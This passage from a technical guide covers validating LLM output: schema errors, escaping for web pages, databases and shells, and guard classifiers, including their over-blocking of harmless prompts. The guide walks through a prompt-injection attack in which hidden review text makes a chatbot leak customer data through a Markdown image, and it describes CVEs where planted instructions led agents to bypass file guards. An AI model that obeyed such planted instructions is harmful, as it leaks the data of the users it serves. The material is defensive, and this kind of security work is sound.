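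Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, and the smallest model called only the search function, with or without constraints. The schema required at least one call, so the output passed. Requiring two calls would have forced the second one, but it would also have forced an unnecessary call on requests that need only one. A one-billion-parameter model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's scoring gave it full marks because it checked only that the required parameters were present, not what they contained.

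Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the same gap in tool calling, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. On 200 test items, constrained decoding raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls with a valid format from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy, the share with the right function and arguments, rose only from 52% to 57.5%. Two other models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy at about 55%.

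A model may also make a valid call when it should make none. When none of the available functions suited the request, Qwen3-8B correctly made no call 91.5% of the time, but Mistral-7B did so only 46%.

Larger models also follow the schema but get values wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only about 49% of its outputs matched the reference answer completely. The most accurate model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of individual values right. These figures overstate the real errors, because the scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the reference said "American". But some errors were real, such as when a model recorded a target market of people aged "25 to 35" from a meeting transcript that gave the range as 15 to 35.

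Enforcing a schema can also turn errors that a validator would catch into errors that it cannot catch. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each. The table shows the results per 100 outputs.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
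| Invalid | 38.5 | about 0 |

A system that discards invalid records would deliver almost the same number of correct ones whether or not the required form is enforced, but with enforcement it would also deliver about 80% more wrong ones. The models' accuracy also fell with enforcement, from 19.7% to 11.0%, if right answers in malformed records are counted.

Ray also had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without schema enforcement, but enforcing the schema cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only error was the duration. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept. Such a narrow pattern suggests a specific defect in this combination of model, schema and software, and other combinations may lose far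 less accuracy.

### Whether the format itself lowers accuracy

Studies disagree about where such losses come from. Lee and colleagues tested six models with downloadable weights on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by only another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

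Luv Verma found the opposite on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points, while enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Verma concludes that the size of the loss depends on the model. But when Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on problems from the same collection, constrained decoding raised its accuracy from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. The model alone cannot explain the loss, and the prompt, schema and decoding software probably matter as well.

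A schema's effect on accuracy probably depends in part on whether it leaves room for reasoning. Geng and colleagues' schema had a reasoning field before the answer field. The order matters because a model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. In a small study of four models, Ray found that accuracy was 26.8% when the schema allowed only an answer, 36.5% when it included a rationale, and 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and put the answer into the schema afterwards. Lee and colleagues likewise recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating solving from formatting.

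### Errors hidden behind other errors

Many developers put the schema in the prompt, validate the output and retry if it fails, without constraining the model at all. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Amit Verma, 2026) studied 3,997 generation attempts of this kind by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered questions in three stages, each with its own schema. They identified the people and things involved, gathered facts about them and then wrote an answer. The validator rejected 1,126 outputs. Verma assigned each one a main fault, giving formatting faults priority.

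| Main fault | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Record wrapped in a Markdown fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Required pattern broken | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the record | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other text that does not parse | 1 | 0.1% |

All these faults concern form. Singh and colleagues also list value errors, where the structure is right but the content is wrong. These were the most common failures in their test.

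A Markdown fence is a row of three backticks above and below a block of code, which lets chat interfaces format the block. A strict JSON parser stops at the first backtick. Verma removed the fences from 681 outputs and validated them again. Only 48.0% passed, and nearly all the others broke a length limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 640 of these outputs, so the 48.0% mostly reflects that model. Of the 41 from Claude Sonnet 5, 37 passed.

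Retries are less useful when a parsing failure hides other errors, because the error message covers only the parsing failure. In all 24 cases where Haiku used up its four attempts at a stage, its first output broke the same length limit as its last.

Hidden errors can also mislead a developer who is comparing prompts. When Verma added examples of correct and incorrect formatting to the prompt, the share of Haiku's outputs with fences fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, but length errors seemed to rise from 14.4% to 22.7%. When errors behind fences are included, length errors hardly changed, going from 37.8% to 36.9%. The new prompt had probably just exposed errors that the fences had hidden.

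Sometimes the schema is too strict. Of 28 outputs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the validator rejected, 18 exceeded a length limit, mostly slightly. All 18 passed when Verma validated the same texts with higher limits. If the receiving program can handle the longer texts, those rejections were false blocks.

### Refining the check

Developers can add rules that compare fields with one another or with trusted records. Amit Verma's schemas, for example, came with code that checked whether the stated number of facts matched the number listed. The code found no violations, but it checked only outputs that had passed every earlier rule. If software can calculate a field, such as a count or a total, that is safer than asking the model for it.

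These rules are usually best checked after generation. The refund shop could write each order's total into the schema as the maximum amount and enforce it during decoding. The mask would then block the second 9 in "499.00", and the model might write "49.00" instead, which is within the limit but still wrong. A check on the finished record would reject 499.00 and reveal the mistake. Researchers are trying to enforce richer rules during decoding, but *AGDecode* (2026), one such attempt, notes that enforcing meaning is much more complex and slower than enforcing form.

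A schema should also allow "unknown", or JSON's empty value, null, when the document doesn't contain the information. If a field must contain a number and the document gives none, constrained decoding forces the model to invent one. Ferguson and colleagues' scoring makes a related distinction between a field with a value, a field marked as empty and a missing field, which separates information that the model invented from information that it overlooked. Developers should track how often each field comes back as "unknown", because a model may also return it for values that are present but difficult to extract.

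Logs should record every layer of failure. If a record is fenced, the validator should note the fence, remove it, validate the contents and log any other errors. The retry message can then include the underlying error, although Verma did not test whether this helps. Schemas should set length limits separately from patterns. Verma's schemas put a 31-character limit on identifiers inside the pattern, so an identifier that was too long produced the same kind of error as one that began with a digit.

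Finally, developers should report correctness separately from validity. Ray recommends four numbers: the share of outputs that follow the schema, the share with the right answer, the share that a task-specific program accepts as correct, and the share that are valid but wrong. The last is the form check's contribution to residual risk. To measure it, developers need either a sample of outputs with known correct values or a program that checks the result.

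## Handling output that another program will display or run

A record can match its schema, contain only correct values and still cause damage in the next program. Suppose the shop adds a name field to its refund records, and a customer is called `O'Brien & Sons <Leeds>`. Browsers, databases and command shells give special meanings to some of the characters in this name. If a developer pastes it directly into a web page, a query or a command, the receiving program may treat part of it as an instruction.

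On a web page, an angle bracket opens a tag, so the browser treats `<Leeds>` as an unknown tag and displays nothing there. In SQL, the language of most databases, an apostrophe ends a text value, so the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. In a typical command shell, the apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes. Without the apostrophe, the ampersand would end the command and start another called "Sons". Accidents like these usually cause an error or a garbled page, but an attacker who can influence the model's output can choose text that forms a working instruction.

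### One text, several treatments

| Where the name goes | Safe form |
|---|---|
| Text of a web page | `O&#39;Brien &amp; Sons &lt;Leeds&gt;` |
| Part of a web address | `O%27Brien%20%26%20Sons%20%3CLeeds%3E` |
| Database query | Unchanged, but sent separately from the query |
| Command | Unchanged, but passed as a separate argument without a shell |

The first two rows show escaping, which replaces special characters with codes that the receiving program turns back into ordinary characters. Each program has its own codes, so no single cleaning step after the model can work for all of them. If the shop escaped names for web pages before saving them, its printed letters would begin "Dear O&#39;Brien". So developers should store the original text and escape it just before use.

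Where the output appears in a page matters too. Some link addresses make the browser run a script when the user clicks. Such an address needs no angle brackets, so escaping meant for ordinary page text can leave it intact. The developer also has to restrict the kinds of address a link may have.

With a parameterised query, the shop's program doesn't need to escape the name. It sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately. The database treats the name as a value, so the name cannot change the command. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output.

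However, placeholders only stop values from running as commands, so they don't help when the command itself is harmful. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a model writes whole queries for a chat feature, and a user asks for one that deletes every table. The shop could write a dozen queries in advance and let the model choose one and fill in the values. If the model must write its own queries, the shop can run them through a database account that can only read a few tables.

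| Receiving program | What can go wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Browser displaying text | Text runs as a script with the signed-in user's access | Escape for the exact place in the page |
| Chat client displaying links and images | An address carries private data to an outside server | Permit only listed domains |
| Database | A value changes the query | Parameterised queries |
| Command shell | Text starts extra commands | Fixed list of commands, with arguments passed separately |
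| File system | A path leads outside the intended folder | Resolve the path, then require it to lie inside the folder |
| Email program | Text adds a script or a misleading link | Escape the text and permit only listed domains |
| Package installer | The model invents a package name, and an attacker publishes malware under it | Install only from an approved list |
| Interpreter running generated code | The code does anything that its account allows | Sandbox with few files and no network access |

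The fault in the first row is cross-site scripting (XSS). The sandbox in the last row is an isolated environment that a system can discard after use. It limits what the code can damage but doesn't show whether the code is correct.

### Forbidden patterns and permitted forms

Developers often start with a list of forbidden patterns, such as script tags or the word "delete". Such lists fail because receiving programs accept many forms of the same instruction. An attacker needs only one variant that the list's author missed, which might use capital letters, encoded characters or a rarely used page element. A browser update can add new variants, and a language model can rewrite text in an unusual form if the prompt asks for it.

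Deleting the forbidden text can even create it. A filter that removes "cat" once from "ccatat" leaves "cat".

A list of permitted forms avoids the guessing. If an order number must be the letter A followed by six digits, no value that passes can contain an apostrophe or a bracket. For a formatted chat reply, the client can keep paragraphs, bold text, lists and tables and display everything else as plain text. It should apply this filter after converting the reply to HTML, because the conversion can create new elements.

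A gap in a permitted list is usually easier to discover than one in a forbidden list, because it causes false blocks, which users tend to complain about, while a miss caused by a gap in a forbidden list may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. But permitted lists work poorly for free text. A rule that allowed only letters and spaces in names would reject O'Brien, so names need escaping instead.

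A check against a permitted list can still miss bad outputs if the comparison is careless. A check that an address *contains* `shop.example` would accept `shop.example.attacker.example`, which belongs to someone else. The check should separate the address into its parts and compare the complete domain. It should also check the scheme, the part before the colon that tells the program how to fetch the address. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-66389* describes a GitHub Copilot tool for fetching web pages that also accepted the addresses of local files, which let it read files outside the project folder without the user's approval.

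### From model output to rendered page

Suppose the shop's chatbot also summarises product reviews. Its prompt contains the reviews together with the customer's order number and email address, and an attacker has hidden instructions to the model in one review. OWASP describes a similar attack on a tool that summarises web pages. Without a check, the data could leave as follows:

1. The model writes an ordinary summary and adds an image in Markdown, the simple formatting language that many chat clients use. The image's address is on `pics.example`, a domain that the attacker controls, and ends with the customer's order number and email address.
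2. The chat client converts the Markdown into HTML, which now contains an image element.
3. The browser requests the picture as soon as the element appears. The customer clicks nothing and may see nothing, because the picture can be a single transparent pixel.
4. The request includes the whole address, so the attacker can read the customer's details in the server's log.

Escaping the address would not prevent this, because it is a valid address and contains no script. A guard model that checks for harmful content might also pass the reply, since most of it is a harmless summary of lamp reviews.

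A list of permitted domains stops the leak between steps 2 and 3. The client compares the image's domain with the list, which contains only `img.shop.example`. Since `pics.example` is not on the list, the client displays the image's caption as plain text. The browser never sends the request, so the customer's details do not reach the attacker.

The client must apply the list before it displays the image. A streaming system that displays text first and withdraws it later would act too late, because the browser may already have sent the request. The client must also apply the list to links. Most links leak data only when the user clicks, but some clients automatically fetch a preview of every link.

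OWASP also recommends a strict Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with each page. The policy can list the domains the page may load images from, and the browser enforces it even if the chat client's own check misses an image it should block. The policy is less useful for links, because it mainly controls what a page loads rather than where its links lead.

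A permitted domain can still leak data if it forwards requests elsewhere or lets outsiders see them. The shop can avoid this by having the model write only a product number, which the client uses to build the image address.

Attacks that steal data through AI assistants remain common. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a flaw, since fixed, that let a single crafted link make the assistant send out company data. In November, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of HTML pages that let crafted content send out chat data even in Lockdown Mode, a more restrictive setting. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, but it shows why each feature that displays model output needs the same restrictions. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click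 attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, together called ReLeak, for stealing data without a click.

### Limiting what a missed output can do

Every treatment above will sometimes fail, and the damage then depends on what the receiving program is allowed to do. Restricting that program's privileges reduces the harm per miss in the formula for residual risk but doesn't change the miss rate.

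Suppose the shop's check misses ten harmful database queries a year. If the queries run through an account that can read and change every table, each might cost $50,000 on average, for a total of $500,000 a year. If the account can only read the current customer's orders, each might cost $200, for a total of $2,000 a year. A better check would have to cut the miss rate by a factor of 250 to achieve the same reduction, for example from 5% to 0.02%.

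MITRE advises running the generative component without special privileges. This advice should extend to the programs that receive its output, because a query written by a model runs with whatever access the database account has, even if the model itself has none. OWASP warns against giving a model more privileges than the user it serves. The shop should take the customer's identity from the login session rather than from the model, because an attacker may be able to influence what the model supplies.

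In an example from OWASP, a chatbot passes its replies to an extension that also offers administrative functions, and one unchecked reply shuts the extension down for maintenance. The chatbot should not have had access to those functions at all, and a separate extension without them would prevent the shutdown, whatever the model wrote.

Tighter privileges cannot remove access that the task requires. The review chatbot may need the customer's order number to answer questions. It can still leak that number, so the shop still needs the list of permitted domains. A coding assistant has to edit files, so its developers must decide which edits need extra protection.

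### The recorded vulnerabilities

GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three records under CWE-1426, all from 2025. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed vulnerability.

CVE-2025-62453 is a flaw involving edits by a coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has special protections for sensitive files. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker with access to a project could bypass these protections by planting a malicious file and waiting for a user to ask Copilot to review it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.105.0 without explaining how, and knew of no attacks that had used it.

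Such protections can fail when they do not cover every way of writing to a sensitive file. Two related flaws, published on the same day, let an agent that had received planted instructions edit sensitive files, such as a project's editor settings, without the editor's usual check. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) describes the fix for CVE-2025-62449, which validates the file paths that the model gives to the editing tools. A second GitHub advisory with the same title describes the fix for CVE-2025-62222, which guards newly created files in the same way as modified ones.

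CVE-2025-31363 affected Mattermost, a workplace messaging program. Its AI plugin included a tool for Jira, a project-tracking system, and did not restrict which domains the model could request. A signed-in user could plant instructions for the model and extract data from any server that the victim could reach. Mattermost fixed the flaw in versions 10.6.0, 10.5.1, 10.4.3 and 9.11.10, presumably by restricting the domains.

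The third record, CVE-2025-55074, hardly belongs under CWE-1426, because checking the model's output would not have fixed the flaw. Mattermost's Agents plugin failed to enforce access permissions, so users could find out when others had read a channel.

GCVE lists no record from 2026 under CWE-1426, but similar flaws appear under other entries. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 32 records under CWE-1427. One of them, CVE-2026-136267, published on 25 November 2026, describes a flaw in Kiro Web, Amazon's online coding tool. Amazon had not properly sanitised content that mixed data with markup, so when an agent repeated crafted content back to the user, Kiro Web could run commands from it in the user's hosted development environment. Amazon rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and has since fixed it.

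The Kiro flaw affected agents running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next. A developer who tested the tool only with other models might have missed it. Tests of a receiving program should therefore feed it dangerous text directly instead of relying on a model to generate some.

The number of records under these entries is a poor measure of how common the problem is. Amazon filed the Kiro flaw under CWE-1427, which concerns how developers build prompts, and under an older entry for command injection. CIRCL's list also includes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that has nothing to do with language models. IBM probably meant to file it under CWE-427, an older entry for programs that load code from an unsafe location.

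### Why MITRE prefers older entries

MITRE discourages the use of CWE-1426 because an older flaw may be the root cause, the entry may change, and people often misinterpret it. MITRE compares many prompt-injection vulnerabilities to second-order SQL injection, where an attacker stores hostile text in a database, perhaps as a user name, and a program later copies it into a new query. With generative AI, the hostile text passes through a model instead of a database, but the receiving program has the same fault.

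MITRE suggests CWE-116 when a product should have escaped the model's output, CWE-94 when it passes the output directly to a component that runs code, and CWE-77 for most other cases of prompt injection. These entries are more useful than "improper validation of generative AI output" to a developer repairing the product. "Improper escaping" points to a specific line of code, whereas a developer given the broader label might retrain the model or add a guard model and leave the faulty line in place.

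Analysts already classify many of the cases this way. *CVE-2025-62449* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies one of the related Copilot flaws as path traversal, an old fault in which a file path leads outside its intended folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62453* (2025) classifies the main Copilot flaw as a protection mechanism failure. MITRE's own example of CWE-1426, the ChatGPT interface, which GCVE identifies as CVE-2024-3402, is also listed under the older entry for cross-site scripting.

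The older weaknesses still matter in ordinary software. SecurityWeek reports that cross-site scripting came first and SQL injection second in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, with command injection and code injection also in the top ten. Developers can defend against them with established escaping libraries, parameterised queries and security tests, provided that they treat model output like text from an unknown user.

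## Classifiers that decide whether content is allowed

Escaping and restricted privileges protect the program that receives an output, but not the person who reads it. If the shop's chatbot tells a customer to repair a lamp while it is plugged in, the browser will still display the advice. Catching such a reply requires checking its meaning, often with a guard model, which is a classifier trained to apply a content policy.

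### How developers build and use a guard model

Developers start with the policy, usually a list of categories such as violence, fraud and self-harm. They then gather many example texts and label each one safe or unsafe, often with a category. Some examples come from real conversations and others from language models. Well-aligned models refuse to write many of the harmful examples, so developers also use models with weaker safety training. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes such a mixture for a classifier made by the US company Astroware. Finally, the developers adjust the weights of a pretrained language model, often a small one, until its classifications match the labels.

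The guard receives the response, usually together with the request, because it could not judge a reply like the bank chatbot's "Yes, I would" without knowing the question. The software should also mark which text is the response. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gave four guards the same texts, first as a user's input and then as a model's response, and all four were more accurate when the texts were given as responses. The score of one guard, WildGuard, rose by 0.32 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

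The simplest output is a label. A guard can also return a score, as in *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a three-billion-parameter guard that answers a yes/no question about the text. Software computes the score from the raw values, z, that the model gives to the tokens "yes" and "no":

score = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

If the values are 2.0 and 0.5, the score is 0.82. This is above Shieldstral's default threshold of 0.5, so the check would block the text. The score may be poorly calibrated, so the share of texts with this score that are bad may not be 82%.

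Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which is slower and can improve accuracy only slightly or not at all. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a two-billion-parameter guard that returns only a label had an average F1 of 77.3 on responses, while two versions of a three-billion-parameter guard that reasons first scored 76.6 and 77.1. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, replaced the written reasoning with internal numerical states. Their guard ran 19 times faster than the guard it learned from, with similar accuracy.

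A guard's written reasons would still help a reviewer if they showed what triggered a block. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared guards' explanations with the passages annotators marked as evidence. For final responses, the best guard's explanations scored only 13.7 out of 100 for word overlap with those passages, although a guard that paraphrased the evidence correctly would also score low.

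### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

A fixed-category guard learns its policy during training. Llama Guard 4, for example, applies its own list of harms unless the operator overrides it, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). This is convenient for harms that almost every service forbids, but whether other content is acceptable depends on the service. *Shieldstral* notes that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could be very harmful on a mental health support platform. A fixed list is also unlikely to include a rule like the bank's ban on recommending particular products.

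*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guard with fixed categories can miss most violations of custom rules. On DynaBench, which tests such rules, the fixed-category guard Qwen3Guard-8B caught 2.25% of violations. DynaGuard-8B, which receives the rules along with the text, caught 68.9%, and 88% of its flags were correct.

A guard of this second type has to learn to apply whatever rule it receives. To teach this, Shieldstral's developers paired the same text with different questions. For a message that encourages someone to set fire to a house while people sleep, the answer is "yes" if the question is about glorifying violence, but "no" if it is about a related category that the message doesn't fit. Feng and colleagues paired the same record of an AI agent's actions with different policies, so that an action such as sending a document breaks one policy and complies with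 another.

Even so, results on one set of rules may not carry over to another. Feng and colleagues' four-billion-parameter guard gave the right verdict on 89.3% of cases in their own test but 71.8% on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1% on Feng and colleagues' test and 80.1% on DynaBench. Each guard did much better on the test its own developers built, so operators should test guards on the rules they intend to enforce before choosing one.

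Supplying the policy can also require more computation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* ran Shieldstral ten times per post to apply a ten-category policy from the social network Bluesky. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a compromise, a guard with more than 80 built-in risk types that the operator can narrow, extend or replace at run time.

### When the request decides the verdict

A guard needs the request as context, but it may learn to judge the request and ignore the response. Astroware's first training set for HaloGuard 2.0 made this easy. In that set, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could match most of the labels without reading the rest of the response.

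Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 pairs of responses. The responses in each pair answered the same request, but one stayed safe while the other turned harmful partway through.

| What the first version of the guard flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful response | 13.9% |
| Both responses | 45.8% |
| Neither response | 40.4% |
| Only the safe response | 0% |

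The guard never flagged the harmless response in a pair while passing the harmful one, an error it would sometimes have made if it had based its verdicts on the responses and made ordinary mistakes. Instead, it mostly gave both responses the same verdict, which suggests that it was classifying the request they shared. On the harmful responses, it typically flagged the text 40 tokens before the harm began.

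Other guards have a similar weakness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured how often features of the prompt leaked into the verdict on a response, and found that this changed the verdict in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several others. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, changed its verdict in 6%. It hides words of the response and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each of two assumptions:

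score = log p(response | request, "unsafe") − log p(response | request, "safe")

A positive score means that the label "unsafe" explains the response better. Both terms include the same request, so a request that only sounds dangerous should not be enough to make the score positive.

### Harmless text with alarming words

Guards also rely on surface words. During the development of HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues saw false blocks on "coke" meaning the drink, "shoot" meaning photography, and "kill the lights". Lek and colleagues showed several guards a request about credit card details a little at a time. The phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving the phrase elsewhere in the request could reverse it.

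XSTest tests for this fault with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and includes harmful prompts for contrast. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 blocked 14.1% of the harmless responses in a companion set. PHTest is a similar collection of harmless prompts, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Lek and colleagues ran 13 guards on PHTest, and the table shows some of the results alongside F1 on BeaverTails, a set of safe and unsafe responses.

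| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts blocked | F1 on BeaverTails responses |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 28.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 67.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 82.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 86.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.1 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 74.6 |

ShieldGemma's false-block rate at its standard threshold seems to be low because it hardly blocks anything. The three guards with an F1 above 80 blocked between 12% and 23% of the harmless prompts. Granite Guardian blocked far more of them and still had a lower F1, so over-blocking isn't simply a consequence of catching more harm.

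Tests on responses show the same problem. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards, and the best one on final responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones and blocked 14.8% of the safe ones. In the running example, where 0.5% of a million daily outputs are bad, a guard with these rates would catch 4,470 bad outputs a day and block about 147,000 good ones. The real number of false blocks would probably be much lower, because the test contains far more attacks and sensitive topics than ordinary traffic does. Even at a tenth of that false-block rate, the guard would block more than three good outputs for every bad one it caught.

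### Familiar tests and unseen cases

A guard can score well on a public benchmark and still do badly on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best guard overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the guards' training data contained some of the public prompts.

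Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole drop. About half of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may be harder. Also, 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones, so a guard that tends to let text through would do worse on the new set even if the prompts were equally familiar. Still, the drop of 57 points is far larger than the sampling margin of about 8 points. Another guard, Granite Guardian 3.2, lost only 6.5 points, though a guard that did badly on both sets would also show a small drop.

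Young also found that two guards sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict, which a system that fails open would treat as approval.

Islam and colleagues isolate the effect of training data better, because they trained the same design on three collections of prompts. The version trained on ToxicChat reached an F1 of 83.7 on ToxicChat's test set, which comes from real conversations. The version trained on another collection, WildGuardMix, reached only 69.3 on the same test, although it scored 88.9 on WildGuardMix's own test set. Since the design and the test were the same, the difference must come from the training examples or from what each collection's labellers counted as unacceptable.

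Both studies tested classifiers on prompts. More recent figures suggest a smaller drop on responses. In a test published in August 2026, Wu and colleagues had four models write new responses to prompts from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B reached an F1 of 82.1 on the English responses, close to its average of 83.6 on six older response benchmarks, as listed by Lenin and colleagues. Llama Guard 3 fell from 70.5 to 64.7 and WildGuard from 81.4 to 68.1. The comparison is rough, because F1 depends on the share of bad outputs in a test, and new responses to old prompts are less novel than entirely new cases.

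A classifier's performance can still drop sharply when requests take unfamiliar forms. When Wu and colleagues used requests that an attacker had encoded, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on final responses fell from 86.1 to 35.2. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports gaps in a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 examples and deployed in March 2026. From April to June, the guard missed requests in unfamiliar forms, such as classical Chinese, and harms that its training had not covered, such as help with gambling. The company trained new versions to close six such gaps.

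Accuracy also varies by language. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English, even though its training data included Hindi. In Wu and colleagues' test, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher on Chinese responses than on English ones, but the two sets came from different prompts and the Chinese set may have been easier.

Other languages can also cause false blocks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware's report on its earlier guard for prompts, describes a trial in which the developers translated only the harmful examples. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless examples too reduced the problem but did not remove it. The smaller released version still blocked 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages,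 compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European ones. An operator therefore needs both error rates for each language the service supports.

### Disagreement about the labels

Some of a classifier's apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark's labels. For *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases where its guard disagreed with a benchmark and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 731 of them (51.5%). One label, for example, marked "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. By Astroware's count, 77% of the apparent misses were labelling errors, but only 3% of the apparent false blocks were. Correcting the labels cut the guard's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

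The corrected rate is probably too low. Astroware judged the cases against its own policy, and it reviewed only those where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so it didn't recheck harmful prompts that both had labeled safe.

A similar review for HaloGuard 2.0 covered 3,107 errors, mostly on responses. The reviewers attributed 66.6% to the guard, 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between policies, with some errors in more than one group. For instance, Astroware's policy allows a rude response that doesn't help with anything harmful, but a benchmark for toxic language would count it as bad, so training can't make a guard satisfy both.

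The same disagreements affect training. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) notes that people and models both make errors when they label examples. Shieldstral's developers removed examples where a second model disagreed with the label, and Lenin and colleagues left out responses on which two judges disagreed. This filtering removes mistakes, but also many of the borderline cases a guard most needs to learn. For a small set, it is better to clarify the rule and relabel the disputed cases.

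### Generated images

A check on a generated image usually runs on the finished picture, so it doesn't have to judge a partial response, but good training data is harder to obtain than for text. A language model can turn a safe sentence into a slightly different unsafe one, but it is hard to alter photographs this way at scale. Shieldstral's developers instead wrote about 2,000 variants of the questions about images and used ordinary photo collections as safe examples. They also labelled an image with text as unsafe if either part was unsafe on its own. This rule misses combinations that are harmful only together, such as a harmless portrait with a caption that falsely calls the person a criminal.

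Image tests also tend to be based on a single content policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that UnsafeBench, a set of real and synthetic images, takes its categories from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work for a service with different rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a test that records the visual details of each image and computes the correct verdict from the policy being applied, so the same image can be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another.

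### Training on boundary cases

The main way to stop a classifier from relying on surface words is to train it on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Astroware did this systematically for HaloGuard 1.0, following a method that Anthropic had used for its own classifiers. HaloGuard's written policy consists of 46 files, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on ordinary topics such as education and programming. The files divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

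Each harmful subcategory comes with a list of words it shares with legitimate uses and a list of the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and fire science. A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic in similar words. Because the same words appear under both labels, the guard has to learn what the person is asking for. Boundary cases make up 48% of the 1.26 million training prompts, harmful prompts 35% and ordinary harmless ones 17%.

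The 0.8-billion-parameter version blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones across seven benchmarks. Its average F1 was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard. These results fit the claim that boundary cases help, but they don't prove it, because the competing guards differ from it in other ways too.

HaloGuard 2.0 compares how well a guard classifies responses before and after an update. Lenin and colleagues studied the first version's errors and created 106,043 new responses, mostly matched pairs of one safe and one unsafe response to the same request. They trained a copy of the guard on these responses and averaged the copy's weights with the original's.

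| Test set | False blocks before | False blocks after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 23.0% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.5% |
| XSTest responses | 14.1% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
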